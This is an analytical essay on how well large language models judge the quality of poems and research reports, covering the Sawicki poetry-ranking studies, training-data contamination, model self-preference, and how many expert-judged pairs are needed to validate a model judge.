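Sawicki and colleagues gave the poems from the 2015 experiment to Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o, two leading models of early 2024. They drew 100 random batches of 15 poems, five from each tier. For each batch, they asked the model to score every poem from 1 to 5, using the whole scale, and to list the poems from highest to lowest. A poem earned from 15 points for first place down to 1 for last. Each poem appeared in about 17 batches, and they ranked all 90 poems by average points.

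The researchers repeated this for five criteria. They also tried putting all 90 poems in one prompt, or giving the model one poem at a time to sort into the three tiers. The table gives some of the correlations with the venue tiers.

| Task | Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting single poems into tiers | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| All 90 poems at once, Quality | 0.57 | rarely finished the task |
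| Batches of 15, Quality | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| Batches of 15, Innovativeness | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Batches of 15, Similarity | 0.83 | 0.70 |

The lay raters' scores for Quality had correlated at -0.33, and their best result was +0.38, for Novelty.

Claude's correlation of 0.87 means that it put at least 74 of the 90 poems in the right third. GPT-4o put at least 68 there, and random guessing would place about 30 correctly. The researchers compared the top 30 places with the Good tier, the next 30 with the Medium tier and the last 30 with the Bad tier. With three groups of 30, the correlation is 1 - S/120, where S adds 1 for each poem that is one tier out and 4 for each poem two tiers out. For Claude, S is 16, so at most 16 poems were in the wrong third.

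The models did worse on single poems partly because they avoided the lowest grade. One older version of GPT-4 rated none of the 90 poems bad, and another rated only one bad. A model ranking 15 poems can't avoid the bottom in this way, because it has to put one of them last. The instructions for single poems also described each tier by where its poems would appear, such as the leading poetry journal or an amateur website, so the models had to guess a venue, which isn't quite the same as judging a poem.

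### Did the models judge quality or recognise the source?

The Good poems came from *Poetry* in 2013 and 2014, and the models were trained on vast amounts of online text. In his doctoral thesis, *The Digital Muse*, Sawicki (2025) calls it highly probable that the training data included those poems. He accepts that the models may have scored some of them highly because they recognised published work. He kept the poems because new ones would have prevented a direct comparison with the 2015 raters.

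The models probably saw the poets' names too. They had to include each poem's author and title in their rankings, and when Sawicki later added AI poems to the test, he gave them invented authors so they wouldn't stand out. The Good tier included the well-known poets Ocean Vuong and Aimee Nezhukumatathil. A judge who recognizes those names has a strong clue to the tier before reading the poems, which is why the Consensual Assessment Technique keeps creators anonymous.

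It is unclear how much this helped. *Sonnet or Not, Bot?* (2024) checked which of its poems appeared in common training datasets or in GPT-4's memory, and found only inconclusive signs that prior exposure helped the model name poetic forms. But naming a form is a different task from judging quality, and knowing that a poet is famous doesn't help a model identify a form.

A model could also do well on poems it had never seen by learning what magazine verse looks like. If most of the beginners' poems rhyme and most of the *Poetry* poems don't, ranking unrhymed poems first would produce a high correlation without assessing quality. The steep drop in scores for the Bad tier doesn't show that the models weren't reacting to surface features, as Sawicki argues it does, because those features may change just as sharply in that tier. Testing a few crude rules, such as ranking by rhyme, on the 90 poems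 would show how much of the 0.87 they could explain.

A further reason for doubt is that both models ranked the Good poems highest and the Bad poems lowest on both Innovativeness and Similarity. The instructions defined Innovativeness as being unlike other poems and Similarity as being like them, so a ranking on one should roughly reverse the other. The models seem to have produced much the same general ranking whatever the criterion, which resembles the halo effect among lay raters. The 2015 workers at least ranked the tiers in opposite directions on the nearest equivalents, Novelty and Typicality.

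#### An uneven comparison with the lay raters

The models also had an easier task than the lay raters. The 2015 workers did not rank the poems, and the sets they saw were not guaranteed to include both strong and weak poems.

The balanced batches are a particular problem for anyone who wants to use the method on new poems. A poem's points depend on the other poems in its batch, so a middling poem will place low among strong poems and high among weak ones. Taking five poems from each tier removes most of that luck, but it requires knowing the tiers in advance. New poems would have to be batched at random. Random batches might work almost as well, since a batch of 15 would usually contain some poems from every tier, but Sawicki and colleagues didn't measure the difference.

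A fair comparison would give lay raters the same batches and the same instruction to rank them. They might still prefer the beginners' poems. In the prose study by Chakrabarty and colleagues, general readers chose directly between two passages and tended to prefer the text that experts rejected.

Even a fair comparison would have only the venue as its standard, not expert ratings. The study is good evidence that two models could reproduce the tiers under these conditions, but much weaker evidence that they would agree with a panel of poets who read the poems without names.

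### Reliable judges with opposite verdicts

Sawicki and colleagues also gave one batch of 15 poems to each model ten times, and the average rankings were very stable, with intraclass correlations of 0.90 to 0.99. They treat this as a sign that the judgements are dependable. But every run will share any bias the model has, so ten runs are more like one person answering ten times than ten separate raters.

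In the thesis, Sawicki had Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o write poems from short summaries of older poems, and kept the best 30 from each. He then mixed each set with the 90 human poems and had both models rank random batches of 16, each with four human poems from each tier and four AI poems. First place earned 16 points.

| Author of the AI poems | Judge | *Poetry* magazine poems | AI poems |
|---|---|---|---|
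| Claude 3 Opus | Claude 3 Opus | 10.08 | 12.68 |
| Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4o | 12.20 | 8.71 |
| GPT-4o | Claude 3 Opus | 10.23 | 12.60 |
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 11.11 | 11.06 |

Claude ranked its own poems well above the professional ones, while GPT-4o ranked the same AI poems well below them. Both judges were almost perfectly consistent from run to run (0.99), so if there is a right answer, at least one of them was consistently wrong. Both had ranked the three tiers of human poems in the expected order, but this did not indicate how either would rank the AI poems.

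The figures only partly support the idea that each model favours its own writing. Claude ranked GPT-4o's poems as high as its own, so it seems to favour prompted AI verse in general. GPT-4o ranked its own poems above Claude's, but each model had chosen the best 30 of its own 100 poems before the test, so the GPT-4o poems were ones that GPT-4o already preferred. A random sample from each model would have tested self-preference more cleanly.

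Both judges ranked poems from fine-tuned models below the professional ones, and mostly below the prompted AI poems. The expert readers of prose, by contrast, disliked text from prompted AI but liked it once the AI was fine-tuned. The comparison is loose because some of the fine-tuned poems contained garbled words and the two studies trained their models on different material. But the judges still preferred the professional poems after an automatic clean-up. Sawicki suggests that model judges may favour the fluent style models tend to use.

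The fine-tuned models also copied existing poems. Before Sawicki removed the copies, the automated selection had ranked a word-for-word copy of Shakespeare's Sonnet 29 first among one model's poems. Ten of another model's top 30 were also copies, including several poems by Yeats. The copies' high scores could mean that the judges can recognise literary merit, as Sawicki infers, but they are equally consistent with the judges rewarding text they have seen before.

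#### Agreement with experts on other kinds of writing

Model judges have also disagreed with experts about stories. *Art or Artifice?* (Chakrabarty et al., 2024) tested models on stories of about 1,400 words. Sawicki and colleagues summarise the result as models doing worse than human experts at both writing and judging them. Those models are now several generations old, so the study is mainly of historical interest. Claude, Gemini and GPT-4 also agreed with lay raters when they scored the five-sentence stories described earlier.

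A more recent case is harder to explain as a difference in taste. In *Capabilities and Evaluation Biases of Large Language Models in Classical Chinese Poetry*, Ma, Yao and Haensch (2026) tested six models on poems in the style of the Tang dynasty, which has strict rules of sound and form. The model judges overrated machine-written poems that imitated common patterns but broke the rules, and their scores diverged from those of human experts. Anyone who knows the rules can check a poem against them, so the judges were missing real faults.

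Model judges may have learned lay preferences, since developers often train models on lay votes. None of these studies tests that. Using a model judge to correct a lay preference would still be unwise without first checking that the model doesn't share it.

### Near-experts and deep experts

A model judge might agree with people who know a subject fairly well but not with specialists. Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, tested for this difference using long research reports written by AI systems. Their judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored each report on whether it covered the necessary points, stayed relevant and supported its claims with citations. They averaged these scores to decide which of two reports was better.

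The study compared the judge with five experts, nearly all in computer science. Four of them acted as "near-experts", assessing answers to existing questions in or close to their field. All five acted as "deep experts", writing new questions about topics they knew very well, usually from their own research, and assessing the answers.

| | Near-experts | Deep experts |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 20 | 25 |
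| Pairs of reports | 60 | 75 |
| Judge agreed with the expert's preference | 65.0% | 57.3% |

Hwang and colleagues conclude that the judge can replace a near-expert but not a deep expert. The data favor that conclusion but are too few to establish it. The judge's true agreement with near-experts could plausibly be anywhere from 24 points higher to 9 points lower than its agreement with deep experts, and the real uncertainty is wider because several pairs came from each question. The deep experts' questions were also new, and one of the AI systems had changed. On one measure, whether each passage was relevant, the judge agreed more with the deep experts.

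The experts often disagreed with each other as well. In a larger comparison on randomly assigned questions, two experts gave the same verdict (one report, the other, or a tie) on 55.0% of pairs, and the judge matched an expert on 51.6%. On the pairs where the experts agreed, which were the clearest cases, the judge matched them only 62.4% of the time, so the similar overall rates don't mean it is almost as good as another expert.

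Newer judges, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1, made little difference when the researchers reran the larger comparison. Agreement with the experts stayed between 51.5% and 57.1%. The models' scores also correlated strongly with each other (0.73 to 0.92), so a panel of several models may be much less independent than it looks. These results apply to judges that average four set measures, and a model that simply chose the better report might do better or worse. The rerun left out the near-expert and deep-expert comparison, so it can't show whether newer models have closed that gap.

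### When a model judge needs expert validation

Hwang and colleagues recommend near-experts when a model judge is meant to imitate general users, and specialists when it has to assess detailed content.

Experts need to validate a model judge when its verdict is supposed to reflect skill or accuracy that lay raters may miss. This is most important when the judge compares AI text with human text, or when developers will train a model on its scores.

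The best check is to have several experts and the model separately judge the same blind pairs. The experts shouldn't see the model's verdicts first. When Hwang and colleagues showed experts a model judge's reasons for disagreeing with them about relevance, the near-experts deferred to it more often than the deep experts did.

The number of pairs depends on how precise the answer has to be. If the model agrees with an expert about 70% of the time, the margin of error is roughly as follows:

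| Pairs | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| 60 | 12 points |
| 100 | 9 points |
| 200 | 6 points |
| 400 | 4 points |

About 200 pairs is a reasonable minimum for each kind of comparison that matters. These margins assume that every pair uses different works.

Pooling results from different kinds of pairs can hide a serious fault in a judge. Suppose a judge agrees with experts on 170 of 200 pairs of human poems (85%), but on only 40 of 100 pairs that set a human poem against an AI one (40%). Its overall agreement of 70% looks respectable, yet it would usually pick the wrong winner between a human poem and an AI one. This is a realistic worry given how Claude and GPT-4o judged the AI poems.

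Having three experts judge each pair would also show how often experts agree with each other, which is the benchmark Kumar and colleagues used for judges of emotional support. If three poets agree on 75% of pairs and the model agrees with them on 73%, the model could reasonably stand in for one of the poets, but it couldn't if it agreed with them on only 60%. The researchers should also look separately at the pairs where all three poets agree, since a good judge should rarely get those wrong.

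Hiring poets to judge short poems is affordable. If three poets each judged 200 pairs at five minutes a pair, they would need 50 hours in total. At $31 an hour, the average that Hwang and colleagues paid their experts, that would cost about $1,550. Judging research reports would cost far more, because those experts took 45 to 50 minutes to compare three reports.

Validation applies only to the model version and instructions tested. When Sawicki and colleagues sorted single poems with three versions of GPT-4, including GPT-4o, the correlations with venue were 0.34, 0.57 and 0.62. A team that changes the model, or rewrites the instructions after seeing where the judge went wrong, should test the judge again on unused pairs.
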